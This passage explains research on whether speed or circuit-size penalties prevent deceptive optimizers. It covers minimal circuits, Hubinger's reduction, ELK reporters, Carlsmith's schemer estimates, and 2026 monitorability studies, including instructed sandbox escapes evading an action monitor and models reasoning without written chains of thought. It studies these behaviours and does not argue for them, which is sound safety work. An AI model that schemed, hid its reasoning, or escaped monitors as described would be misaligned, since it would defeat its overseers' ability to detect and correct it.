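The penalties on time and memory all leave some weight on a program's length, and simulated agents get their advantage from having short programs. *Open question* (Christiano, 2018) considers ignoring length and selecting only for efficient computation. It asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could be a deceptive optimizer, which pursues its own goal and performs well only while doing so serves that goal. Christiano suspected that it could not. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that it could, provided that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks works by learning.

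### Skipping the question of whether to predict well

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT, and its output can feed any number of later gates. Jackman (2026) defines a circuit's size as the number of gates with two inputs, so NOT gates don't count. Testing whether two bits differ therefore takes three gates: an OR, an AND, and a second AND that combines the OR's output with the negation of the first AND's output. The minimal circuit for a task has the fewest gates of all circuits that reach a given level of performance.

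Christiano imagines searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and using it to predict the future. The search may find an agent that predicts well because it has realized that only good predictors survive. Christiano had already described this problem for Solomonoff induction, and he traced it to "too much compute".

If the agent does some complex reasoning to decide whether to predict well, a smaller circuit can go straight to the answer "yes". Suppose, for illustration, that a circuit computes an honest prediction g, a harmful prediction h, and a signal s that is 1 when honesty serves the agent. Its output is

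(s AND g) OR (NOT s AND h).

If s is 1 on every input that counts toward performance, replacing s with the constant 1 leaves the output equal to g. The designer can then delete the three gates that combine the signals, along with all the gates used only to compute s or h. The resulting circuit is smaller and can't switch away from predicting well. Saving even one gate shows that the original circuit was not minimal.

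Christiano also describes the intuition another way. The part of the agent's circuit that does the work of solving the task is itself a smaller circuit. Extracting it might be very difficult, but choosing the smallest circuit covers every possible way of extracting it.

Circuit size also removes much of the advantage that simulated scientists had under the speed prior. A minimal circuit can't contain a universe that evolves the same way whatever the input, because constants could replace all of that universe's gates. At most, it can contain conclusions that the universe's inhabitants would have reached. If their reasoning depends on the input, the circuit needs gates for every step of it. A scientist who derives an approximation in 10^18 steps may save a million bits of program length, but building the approximation directly into the circuit would take far fewer gates than simulating the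 scientist.

Christiano did not think the answer itself would matter much, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favor simplicity. He hoped working on the question would produce concepts useful for more important problems.

### Why a proof is hard to find

The obvious way to prove that it cannot would be to give a procedure that turns any deceptive circuit into a smaller one that solves the same task. In the example above, the procedure would find s and replace it. But a circuit may mix its computations so that no single gate carries the signal. In the extreme case, cryptographic obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that it computes the same function but nobody can efficiently work out how. Christiano concludes that no efficient procedure could shrink every deceptive circuit, which rules out most of the obvious strategies for a proof.

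A commenter pointed out that the procedure need not be efficient, since the conjecture is only that a smaller circuit exists. Proofs that something exists, without an efficient way to find it, are common in circuit theory. For example, there are too few small circuits to compute all the functions of n bits, so most functions need roughly 2^n/n gates, but this argument doesn't identify any particular one.

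Obfuscation also makes circuits larger, so an obfuscated agent would have a smaller, unobfuscated counterpart. Christiano said this was why he believed the conjecture. But he thought a proof could not treat obfuscation as a special case, because it is only one way a circuit can be tangled.

Finding the smallest circuit may be infeasible even when the function is given explicitly. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide, given a complete table of a function's values, whether some circuit with at most s gates computes it. Checking a proposed circuit is easy. But Jackman notes that it has been a major open question for at least 75 years whether the problem is NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

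### What would count as deceptive?

A proof would also need a definition of a deceptive optimizer, and the natural definitions cover circuits that nobody would call deceptive. One definition is a circuit that does more optimization than its task requires. Suppose the task is to guess what a powerful agent will do, but 5% of the time a random action replaces the agent's choice. The smallest circuit that guesses well enough will not reproduce the noise, so its guesses will serve the agent's goals more consistently than the behavior it predicts. The circuit therefore meets the definition even though it has no hidden motive.

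Some tasks also require a circuit to simulate agents. If the task is to print the successive states of a Turing machine described in the input, and that machine simulates a human, then even the minimal circuit simulates a human. Christiano accepted that the conjecture would need an assumption that excludes such tasks. But his own example was the task of predicting his behavior, and it's not obvious how an assumption could exclude the Turing machine task and still allow that one.

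Another commenter described a task in which a circuit learns to predict an opponent's moves in a series of training games. The opponent knows that later games will be different, so during training it imitates a player whose style invites a particular reply, which it can then exploit. The minimal circuit that predicts the training games contains the imitated player, and anyone who relies on the circuit loses the later games. The deception comes from the environment and would mislead an honest predictor too.

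Wei Dai raised a more basic difficulty, using human evolution as an analogy. An organism would need a lot of computation to work out from first principles how to maximize its descendants. Humans instead evolved to directly desire things that used to help them reproduce, such as tasty food and friends. A minimal circuit for reproducing in a certain range of environments might also pursue such subgoals directly, and keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer help.

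Christiano agreed and distinguished two cases. An upstream optimizer pursues something that leads to good performance, as an appetite for food leads to survival. A downstream optimizer pursues something that good performance leads to, such as its own continued existence, and performs well as a means to that end. Only a downstream optimizer has to work out whether it should predict well, so the conjecture's shortcut saves gates only in that case. He thought upstream optimizers were more likely but easier to deal with.

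### Fewest gates, least depth and shortest running time

"Smallest" and "fastest" can favor different designs, though discussions of the conjecture often treat them as the same. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Computing the AND of eight bits takes seven two-input gates, whether they form a chain of depth 7 or a balanced tree of depth 3. A program can read the bits one at a time and stop at the first 0. It reads all eight in the worst case, but only about two on average if the bits are random. A circuit can't stop early, since all its gates are present for every input.

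This matters for lookup tables, which can store answers without containing an agent. The figures below are for a table of about a million one-bit answers with no pattern in them. The running times assume a machine that can read any entry directly.

| Quantity to minimize | Cost of the table | Where unnecessary reasoning can escape the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gates | Tens of thousands of gates | Nowhere, unless the same gates also do useful work |
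| Depth | A few dozen layers | In gates that work alongside the longest path |
| Worst-case running time | About 20 steps | On inputs that would otherwise finish early |
| Average running time | About 20 steps | On rare inputs, where it adds little to the average |

Minimizing depth is the weakest safeguard against deception. If one hard input requires a path of 1,000 gates, the circuit can also use any number of paths of up to 1,000 gates on easy inputs. Minimizing worst-case running time has the same weakness.

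Gate count also limits how much information a circuit can store, so it gives some preference to simple solutions. But a short program that repeats the same instructions can still require a large circuit, because each repetition needs its own gates. A small circuit also does not necessarily generalize. The smallest circuit that reproduces one day's weather outputs a constant, and a circuit that fits a longer record may just compress it.

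A Turing machine computation of t steps can be converted into a circuit with at most on the order of t² gates. A fast program therefore has a fairly small circuit, but the smallest circuit need not resemble the fastest program, so a proof of the conjecture for gate count would not automatically apply to S_Kt or to any other prior based on running time.

### Hubinger's reduction

Hubinger starts from the same contrast between simplicity and speed. Many short programs are powerful optimizers with simple goals, and most of those goals differ from the designer's. Such a program may perform well in training so that it can pursue its own goal later, but it has to spend time checking whether training is over. An honest program doesn't need to check, so penalizing computation should favor it. Hubinger argues that this penalty may fail when the circuit itself does machine learning.

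Hubinger models each task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, probabilities for moving between states, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy chooses an action in each state, and its value is its expected total reward. Hubinger also assumes a test, C(π, x), that is true when policy π behaves deceptively in state x. A policy counts as deceptive if the test is true in at least one state.

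The reduction then goes as follows.

1. Take tasks T₁ to T_k and a required value B. Let π_learn be the minimal circuit whose average value over the k tasks is at least B. Assume that this circuit first searches for a policy suited to the task it faces and then runs that policy.
2. Assume that on one of the tasks, T_bad, the search finds a deceptive policy, so C is true in some state of T_bad.
3. Join the tasks into a single task, T*. Its states are all the states of the original tasks, each labelled with the task it came from. An episode starts by picking one of the k tasks at random, with equal probability, and then a starting state from that task.
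4. Keep the original actions, probabilities and rewards in every state, and allow no movement from one task to another. The value of any policy π in the joined task is then

   V*(π) = (V₁(π) + … + V_k(π)) / k.

5. Require a value of at least B in the joined task. By the formula, a circuit meets this requirement exactly when its average over the original tasks is at least B. The minimal circuit for T* is therefore π_learn (if several circuits tie, the same choice works for both).
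6. The states of T_bad are also states of T*, so C is true somewhere in T*. The minimal circuit for this single task is deceptive.

### A version with three tasks

Suppose the three tasks are to recognize handwritten digits, identify birds, and forecast traffic. The input for each task includes labelled examples. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a circuit must average at least 0.95. The gate counts here are invented. A circuit built directly for any one task needs 400,000 gates. A circuit that learns from the examples needs 900,000, but the same circuit works for all three tasks.

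| Tasks in the set | Separate circuits | One circuit that learns | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 400,000 | 900,000 | Separate |
| Digits and birds | 800,000 | 900,000 | Separate |
| Digits, birds and traffic | 1,200,000 | 900,000 | Learning |

The minimal circuit for each task alone solves it directly and might be safe. The minimal circuit for all three tasks together is one that learns. Suppose its search finds honest policies for digits and birds, which score 0.97 each. For traffic, it finds a policy that scores 0.96 and gives a deliberately false forecast in one case out of a thousand, when the forecast will decide where a city builds its next road. The average score is about 0.967, so the circuit passes. The false forecasts lower that average by at most about 0.0003.

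Minimizing gates does little to prevent this choice of policy. The circuit needs a section that runs whatever policy the search finds, and that section must have room for the largest policy any of the tasks requires. An honest traffic policy and a deceptive one use the same gates if both fit in that space. The designer has minimized the combined size of the search and this section, but the policy is data passed from the first to the second.

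According to Hubinger, a minimal circuit that learns is only as safe as the fast training procedure inside it. If real-world data mostly follow a simplicity prior, this procedure will probably favor simple policies. In that case, the argument that simple programs are likely to be deceptive applies to those policies.

### How much the reduction establishes

In a comment on the post, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth observed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception. C could just as well test whether a policy prints a prime number. The proof doesn't use the assumption about searching either. It needs only a circuit that is minimal for the whole set of tasks and satisfies C on one of them.

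Wentworth restated Hubinger's result as an equivalence between two open problems. If the minimal circuit for some set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then the minimal circuit for some single task is deceptive. The converse holds because a set can contain just one task.

Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but replied that the details about searching make the assumptions plausible for deception in particular. So the case against the conjecture depends on whether minimal circuits learn and whether their learning produces deceptive policies. Combining the tasks is sound, but it is not evidence on either point.

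Rohin Shah doubted that a minimal circuit would learn. People use machine learning for tasks like image classification because they don't know how to write a good program directly. The minimal circuit doesn't have this limitation, because it is the smallest of all possible circuits for the task, including those nobody knows how to find. Shah argued that if the minimal circuit omits deception because it is unnecessary computation, it should also omit search and contain the search's result instead. A circuit that has to handle several tasks could identify the task and then run a built-in policy for it.

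Hubinger replied that this becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, because a lookup table grows with every new problem while a learning algorithm stays roughly the same size. His example is finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, one whose graph curves upward like a bowl. He would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill.

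In the three-task example, which design is smaller depends heavily on how many gates the direct circuits can share. If they share 200,000 gates and need another 200,000 for each task, the direct design takes 800,000 gates for three tasks and is smaller than the learning design. A fourth task brings it to a million gates, which makes the learning design smaller. If each task adds only 10,000 gates, the learning design isn't smaller until the 71st task. If a single formula solves all the tasks, the direct design might always be smaller. For example, the minimum of ax² + bx + c is at −b/2a whenever a is positive, so no number of such problems would make gradient descent worthwhile.

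Shah accepted that a table could not handle infinitely many inputs, but expected the best solution to combine very good heuristics that solve the problems directly. In this view, learning is for someone who doesn't yet know enough to write those heuristics down. A search can easily be smaller than a table. For 100-bit inputs with one-bit answers, a table without any pattern needs about 10^28 gates, while a search that takes a billion steps needs at most about 10^18. Neither figure limits how small a circuit of good heuristics could be.

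Hubinger also cites Ortega and colleagues, who argue that a learner with limited capacity may acquire a learning algorithm even when nobody has presented its task as a set of learning problems. This makes the joined task look less contrived, though a commenter objected that their proof concerns how the data are generated, not whether the trained model performs a search. Their argument is also about what a learner may acquire during training, and the smallest possible circuit could differ from that.

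Christiano later called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question of whether minimal circuits are free of deceptive optimizers, since a minimal circuit may itself learn and so produce them. But he also asked whether the search for minimal circuits ever causes the deception. In Hubinger's construction, the search that the circuit runs as it learns causes it. If searching for small circuits is safe, a designer might be able to make that inner search look for small circuits too.

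Christiano sketched how this might work for forecasts that nobody can check for many years. Suppose the designer uses a safe search to find a model M. To make a forecast, M runs an unsafe search for a smaller model X that does well on a few examples, and reports X's prediction. A human evaluator has only X's performance on those examples as evidence for the forecast. M could instead have searched safely for a model X* and reported its prediction. An evaluator who understands why safe search is better would trust X* more whenever the two models disagree. Rewarding M according to the evaluator's judgment would then push M toward searching safely.

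This works only if the safe search performs about as well as the unsafe one and the evaluator can tell which of them M used. Christiano was unsure whether anyone could apply a penalty on computation recursively in this way, but he did not want the counterexample to scare people away from such penalties. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have proved the conjecture or found a specific task whose minimal circuit is demonstrably a deceptive optimizer.

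### Forwarding the guarantee

Hubinger calls the remaining problem "forwarding the guarantee". The designer selects a small or fast program and wants any search within that program to select small or fast policies too. Ideally, the best search program under the designer's prior would use that same prior in its own search, and any search inside the policy it chose would then use it too.

Ordinary speed penalties don't achieve this. If a program tries n candidate policies and then uses one of them, its running time is roughly

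n × (m + f + l) + f*,

where m is the time to generate a candidate, f the time to run it on test data, l the time to score it, and f* the time the chosen policy takes on the actual problem. Suppose n is 10,000, m is 100 steps, f and f* are 1,000 each, and l is 10. The total is 11,101,000 steps. A policy that ran a hundred times faster would save 990 steps, less than 0.01% of the total. Trying even one more candidate to find it would cost 1,110 steps. The fastest search therefore accepts the slower policy.

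In 2022, two researchers whom Hubinger mentored looked for penalties that would pass from one level of search to the next. One began with a simple model in which the inner search runs many programs in parallel and keeps adding longer ones. The program this search finds first has a low combination of running time and length, and the designer can adjust the weight of each by changing how quickly the search adds programs. The researcher hoped to find a weighting that would stay the same from one level to the next.

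But a slight change in the outer prior can make a completely different program the best, and that program then searches with a completely different balance. Standard fixed-point theorems usually require the balance to vary continuously with the prior, so they don't apply. A prior that strongly favored speed would probably also select a more sophisticated search than this one.

The same researcher proposed restricting circuits to trees, in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. The idea was that a tree can't share components between tasks, so it must contain a separate part for each one. Each part of the smallest tree would then have to be as small as possible, since shrinking any part would shrink the whole. This was only a sketch, and it seems to have a gap. The joined task presents one problem at a time, so the same gates can handle different tasks at different times without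 any gate's output feeding two others.

Even if the argument worked, the restriction would make circuits much larger, because a tree has to compute a value again each time the value is used. If a computation has 20 stages and each stage uses the previous result twice, the tree needs about half a million copies of the first stage. The researcher also expected the restriction to encourage lookup tables and perhaps prevent generalization.

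Another of the researcher's proposals gives the model a tool for testing programs. The model submits a candidate, the tool runs it on a training set and returns its average score, and the designer reduces the penalty for that computation. In the earlier example, removing that penalty entirely takes f and l out of the sum inside the brackets, leaving n × m + f*, or 1,001,000 steps. The chosen policy's 1,000 steps are still a small part of the total, and the penalty now mainly favors policies that are quick to generate, which may be close to favoring simple ones. The model could also disguise other work as tests to reduce its penalty. And for most real tasks, nobody knows which smaller problems the inner search should solve, so nobody can supply the right training sets.

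The researcher also considered making the search explicit by having the model either answer the problem or output a new learning program, which would face the same choice. The designer would penalize only the running time of the program that finally answers. If the new program receives the original problem, the first program can solve the problem without penalty and output a program that prints the answer. If the new program is instead written without knowledge of the problem, it can't specialize, which was the reason for searching. The earlier programs can also use unlimited time and length.

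The other researcher tried to measure the chosen policy's running time indirectly. The designer pauses training and retrains a copy of the model to stop just before it runs that policy. In the example, the copy takes 11,100,000 steps and the original takes 11,101,000, so the policy takes 1,000 steps, and the designer can penalize only those. Each time the designer calculates the penalty, it takes about 11 retrainings in this example to find the right stopping point.

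The method assumes that retraining does not change the order in which the model tries its candidates. It also fails if the model runs several candidates at once, because no single stopping point separates the chosen policy from the rest. A deceptive policy that knows about the method could split itself into two parts, so that the designer mistakes the second part for the whole policy and doesn't penalize the first.

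An appendix to this second researcher's work uses maze games to describe a failed approach. Each maze has fire exits that lead out through long tunnels. Leaving by a fire exit is simpler to describe than solving the maze but takes more steps, so it represents a simple but slow deceptive policy. A model that has learned the purpose of fire exits avoids them even when the sign is in another language, while one that has learned only to avoid red doors marked "exit" may walk through a yellow one. A deceptive model solves every maze during training and takes the exits afterwards.

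The proposal was to mix complete mazes with partly solved ones. The model could finish a partly solved maze with a quick routine and no search. A speed penalty would then encourage it to collect such routines and combine them to solve complete mazes. But some problems do not divide into easier parts, and combining the fastest solutions to the parts does not always give the fastest solution to the whole. The model may also use the routines only on partly solved mazes and still search when it gets a complete one. It would have no routine for an unfamiliar problem, which the researcher considered the most serious flaw.

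Finding the exact minimum would take too much computation. A training method that could always find the smallest circuit in polynomial time, given the table of a function's values, would solve the minimum circuit size problem, and an efficient solution to that problem would break the one-way functions that cryptography depends on. A practical method would probably have to accept circuits somewhat larger than the minimum. For the three-task circuit, an excess of 1% is 9,000 gates, while checking whether a 20-bit date has passed a fixed deadline takes about 20 gates. Even a proof that the smallest circuit is never deceptive would therefore not rule out deception in a circuit 1% larger.

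## Penalizing computation in trained neural networks

Developers of neural networks fix the shape of a network and then use gradient descent to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, until it performs well. They don't search through circuits for the smallest one. Many settings of the parameters may fit the training data equally well, so the outcome also depends on which settings the training process tends to favor. In the early 2020s, alignment researchers asked whether penalizing computation could make training favor honest networks.

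### Translating what a model knows or simulating what a human believes

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a plan and camera footage and predicts what the camera will show next. Its reporter reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can check the answers only in situations they understand, so the designers train the reporter on those and hope it stays honest elsewhere.

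Two different reporters would get a perfect score on this training data. The direct translator reads the diamond's location from the predictor's own model of the vault. The human simulator works out what a person who watched the predicted video would believe. If a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so well that nobody could notice, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. If the labelers make mistakes, the simulator scores better than the translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

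The human simulator is not a malign hypothesis, but it also fits all the data, so the data can't rule it out. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty to add to the training objective that would disfavor it.

To compare the penalties on the simulator and the translator, they treat both the predictor's model of the world and the human's as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and inference means calculating the probabilities of the unobserved variables from the observed ones. The simulator has to contain the entire human net, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity therefore favors the translator only if those definitions are simpler than the human net. But they can grow without any obvious limit as the predictor's net gets larger and stranger, while the human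 net stays the same size.

A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up the answer. But if the predictor's net has 10^13 variables, looking up the answer may mean reading a great many of them.

The translator reuses inference that the predictor has already done, an advantage that might grow with the predictor. Perfect inference is too slow to be practical, so the simulator can become more accurate only by computing for longer. Suppose the translator always needs 10^10 steps and is right 99.9% of the time, while the simulator is right 99% of the time with 10^9 steps and 99.9% of the time with 10^12. If training requires 99% accuracy, the simulator needs a tenth as many steps as the translator, but at 99.9% it needs a hundred times as many.

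So the penalty works only if the training questions require hard enough inference. General difficulty isn't enough, since neither reporter could decrypt an encrypted message. Translating also has to save more time than any other change to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to build such a dataset, but they thought this counterexample "offers much more hope" than their earlier ones.

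Evan Hubinger was more skeptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). He argued that a usable speed prior also has to favor simplicity, and that the translator may be far more complex than the simulator. He had found many extra terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but none that worked without a simplicity term.

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the theft happened, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the rip will be visible.

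This penalty fails against a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera perfectly and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera shows a false picture, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen. If a reporter answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, it finishes before the translator.

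Checking the reporter's answers across many inputs might make simulation take more computation. If two situations are nearly identical and tampering is obvious in only one, a simulator that reports tampering only in that one looks suspicious. To pass the check, it has to give consistent answers across all the inputs that people might compare. Christiano and colleagues suspected that it could do this without needing more computation as the predictor grows, though they called their argument "very far from watertight".

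The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their work, later invited other proposals. Some tried to expose simulators by adding tasks that involve predicting humans. In *ELK prize results*, ARC replied that an obfuscated simulator could do badly on those tasks and would still be simpler and faster than the translator if simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating.

### The extra reasoning that scheming requires

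A speed penalty might also penalize deceptive optimizers, because they need extra reasoning to decide to perform well. Hubinger gives three reasons this might not work: the honest model may need a longer description, the deceptive model may store its conclusion instead of deriving it each time, and a model that searches for algorithms may choose simple ones over fast ones.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how much computation this extra reasoning might require. He uses "schemer" to mean an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer has to decide to do this and then keep checking whether it could escape or take over. It may also try to sabotage its developers' work in the meantime, and avoiding being caught would require still more reasoning.

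Carlsmith thought the decision might be easy for a capable model, but that checking for opportunities could be much harder if developers set traps. He compared the schemer's position to planning a coup in a heavily monitored state where the police keep staging false opportunities. Waiting too long gives people more time to make AI safe, perhaps with the schemer's help, but if the schemer spends too much effort looking for a chance to escape, it performs worse on its task.

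His rough estimate covers only the decision to scheme. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the decision takes ten steps and the network starts the task only after that, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation.

A schemer may need fewer parameters because its goal can be simpler than the one its designers intended. Carlsmith assumed that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%. Since this is a thousand times smaller than the percentage of extra computation a schemer needs, he guessed that the extra computation outweighs the saving in parameters. His guess also requires that training doesn't penalize a given percentage of parameters a thousand times as strongly as the same percentage of computation, and nobody has measured the relative strength of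 these penalties.

A network could also avoid much of the speed penalty by reasoning about its goal in parallel with the task, or by remembering the decision. Carlsmith noted that a remembered decision takes up space, which offsets some of the space saved by a simpler goal. Training might then keep the stored instruction to perform well and discard the goal that produced it. He concluded that the speed penalty probably outweighed the simplicity benefit, but that other details, such as how early training stops, could easily matter more than either.

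### Combining speed and simplicity

An anonymous post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), makes a more optimistic case by comparing three simplified programs.

| Program | What it stores | What it does in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A goal close to the one that training rewards | Pursues that goal |
| Fast deceiver | That goal, a simpler goal of its own, and a test for whether training is over | Runs the test, then pursues one of the goals |
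| Simple deceiver | Only the simpler goal | Works out that it must pass training and what training rewards, then does so |

The fast deceiver is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest program, so it scores worse under any combination of the two penalties. The simple deceiver is shorter than the honest program but slower, so which of them scores better depends on how many bits of description each extra step counts for.

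A logarithmic penalty on running time has almost no effect on a deceiver whose scheming makes it only slightly slower, but a fixed penalty per step can have a large one. Suppose the honest program takes a billion steps, and the deceiver is 10,000 bits shorter but takes 1% longer. S_Kt, whose penalty is logarithmic, subtracts about 0.014 bits for the extra time, so the deceiver gets more weight. A per-step penalty with β = 0.999 subtracts about 14,400 bits for the extra ten million steps, so the honest program gets more weight.

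The post argues that storing a useful fact usually takes less computation than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider wrong answers too. Its empirical evidence is that a few years of better heuristics have improved chess programs as much as an exponential increase in computing power would. This evidence is only loosely relevant, since human programmers found those heuristics and the comparison doesn't measure what gradient descent favors.

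In the comments, a reader objected that all three programs share a general-purpose search routine that accepts any goal, and that nobody knows how to train a network whose search routine is separate from its goal. The author replied that a goal spread through many heuristics would take more space to store, which would strengthen the argument. But if the heuristics for the task are inseparable from the goal, the three programs may not represent the networks that training could produce.

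The argument also omits the possibility that a network acquires a bad goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and later deceives its developers to protect that goal. Such a network would be deceptive because of its training history, even if an honest network would rank higher under the combined penalty.

### What a network of fixed size leaves to penalize

An ordinary feedforward network sends every input through the same layers, and each layer performs the same number of operations whatever its parameters are. A single run, called a forward pass, therefore takes about as much computation for an honest network as for a deceptive one of the same shape. A penalty on running time would add the same amount to the training objective for both. Scheming still takes up capacity that could go to the task, but training creates pressure to remove it only if the task needs that capacity.

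A designer who wants to favor speed has to vary something else. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (Colognese, 2022) describes several options, including the first four in this table.

| What varies | How the designer uses it | Where needless computation may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Train a small network and move to a larger one only if it fails | On easy inputs, which get as much computation as hard ones |
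| Number of forward passes | Feed the output back in, and allow more passes until performance is good | On tasks that need fewer passes |
| Passes for each task | Train a second model to predict how many the task needs | Where the network misleads the second model |
| Layer that gives the answer | Attach outputs to earlier layers and penalize late answers | Where the network delays its work to get more layers |
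| Written reasoning | Limit or penalize its length | In computation that produces no text |

Choosing the number of passes for each task leaves less room for scheming than setting one limit for all tasks, but computation still increases in large jumps. If an honest solution needs slightly more than two passes, the network gets three, which leaves most of the third pass free for other uses, far more than Carlsmith's ten steps would need.

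The anonymous post proposes starting with few passes and slowly adding more, on the grounds that both deceivers contain the honest program's method of doing the task, so the honest program should succeed first. But *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* points out that one increase in the number of passes could admit several kinds of program at once. The method also depends on the network starting each episode afresh. With memory between episodes, a deceiver could work out its strategy once and reuse it a million times, so the extra computation per episode would be negligible.

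Reducing network size has another drawback. Experiments have found a pattern called double descent, in which test performance improves as networks grow, then gets worse, then improves again. Performance is worst near the size at which the network can just fit all its training data. Hubinger argued that selecting the smallest network that fits would yield a network of about this size. He suggested penalizing depth instead, since networks with a wide range of proportions perform about equally well. A commenter objected that double descent experiments usually vary width, and that networks of equal depth run at about the same speed, so the experiments are not evidence about speed.

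A preference for speed can also produce solutions that fail in new situations. Hubinger's example is a network that learns to predict balls bouncing in a box. If only nearby balls collide during training, the fastest method checks only those pairs and fails once the balls mix. A simpler method would check every pair. More varied training data would help, but rejecting networks that fail a further test might not. A commenter on Colognese's post argued that most lookup tables that pass would be the old ones with just enough entries added for the test.

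Hubinger took the human brain as one piece of evidence that favoring speed is compatible with ability. The brain has a large memory but performs sequential steps slowly, so it probably favors fast algorithms. This doesn't show that the preference for speed makes people capable or gives them good values. He concluded that favoring speed probably increases safety overall but might make systems less competitive. He also thought that larger networks favor simplicity over speed, because they let simple algorithms use more computation. If he was right, the growth of networks has weakened this defense.

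### Experiments up to December 2026

As of December 2026, no known experiment directly tests whether a speed penalty reduces deception in neural networks. One could test this by training networks of different depths to the same score, giving each an opportunity to cheat that takes several steps to recognize, and comparing how often they cheat. The closest existing experiments measure monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing. Many use the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

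Carlsmith suggested putting models under time pressure and making them plan in text that people can read. These measures can conflict. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper presented in 2026, finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a model that became harder to monitor after training compressed its reasoning. Further training that rewarded reasoning informative about the model's output made it easier to monitor again. A penalty on length could make deception harder to detect, though neither result shows that shorter reasoning makes a model more deceptive.

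A limit on text restricts scheming only if the model needs text to scheme, and recent models can do more without it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report that several properties that help people monitor models are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on their tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are, not how many steps the model took internally, but they suggest that a model could easily make a short deduction about how to behave in training without writing it down.

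Ordinary progress in training seems to drive this change. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that unwritten reasoning in models at OpenAI improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and developers try to lower it during the first stage of training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of this correlation. Preserving a speed penalty on scheming would therefore conflict with lowering perplexity, one of developers' main measures of progress.

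In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control overall over what they write, and that this control increased with model size but fell as models reasoned for longer. AISI found that newer models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Limiting length might therefore also make it easier for a model to hide its reasoning.

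In another AISI test of how hard it is to avoid detection, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. According to 凤凰网, a prerelease version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of all episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in at most about 16% of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This fits Colognese's view that checks make deception more demanding, but the models were following instructions, so the test doesn't measure whether they would choose to deceive.

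The experiment closest to varying depth uses Ouro, a family of language models that can run the same layers repeatedly before producing each word. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two Ouro models on eight tasks, varying the number of repetitions. On most tasks, this had little effect on the length of the written reasoning. Going from four repetitions to eight doubles the computation in those layers for each word, but a penalty on text length would miss nearly all of the increase.

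## Learners that say "I don't know" when hypotheses disagree

Penalties on time, memory and circuit size may still leave malign hypotheses with enough weight to matter. A learner can limit their influence by acting only when its hypotheses agree and asking a trusted person when they don't. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) formally defined this kind of learner in *Knows What It Knows* and called it KWIK. They wanted to improve exploration in reinforcement learning and did not discuss malign hypotheses. A KWIK learner avoids serious errors if one of its hypotheses is true, but it may have to ask an enormous number of questions.

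### Predicting accurately or not at all

Li and colleagues begin with an agent that repeatedly crosses a small network and learns the cost of a link only by using it. The agent first takes the middle of three paths, which costs 13, and fits a simple formula to the costs it has seen. The formula predicts a cost of 14 for the top path, but the true cost is 12. The agent therefore keeps taking the middle path and never collects the data that would correct its estimate. An agent that recognized that its data did not determine the top path's cost would try that path and learn the true cost.

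In the formal version, the learner has a class H of hypotheses, each a function from inputs to outputs. An adversary picks the true function from H and then chooses the inputs. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction or defers by answering "I don't know". Every prediction must be within ε of the true output, and the whole run fails if any prediction is not. The learner observes the output only when it defers. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of deferrals must stay below a fixed limit whatever inputs the adversary chooses.

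If H is finite and observations contain no noise, the enumeration algorithm meets these conditions. It keeps the hypotheses that fit every output seen so far. When they all agree on a new input, it outputs their shared prediction. Otherwise it defers, receives the true output, and removes the hypotheses that were wrong.

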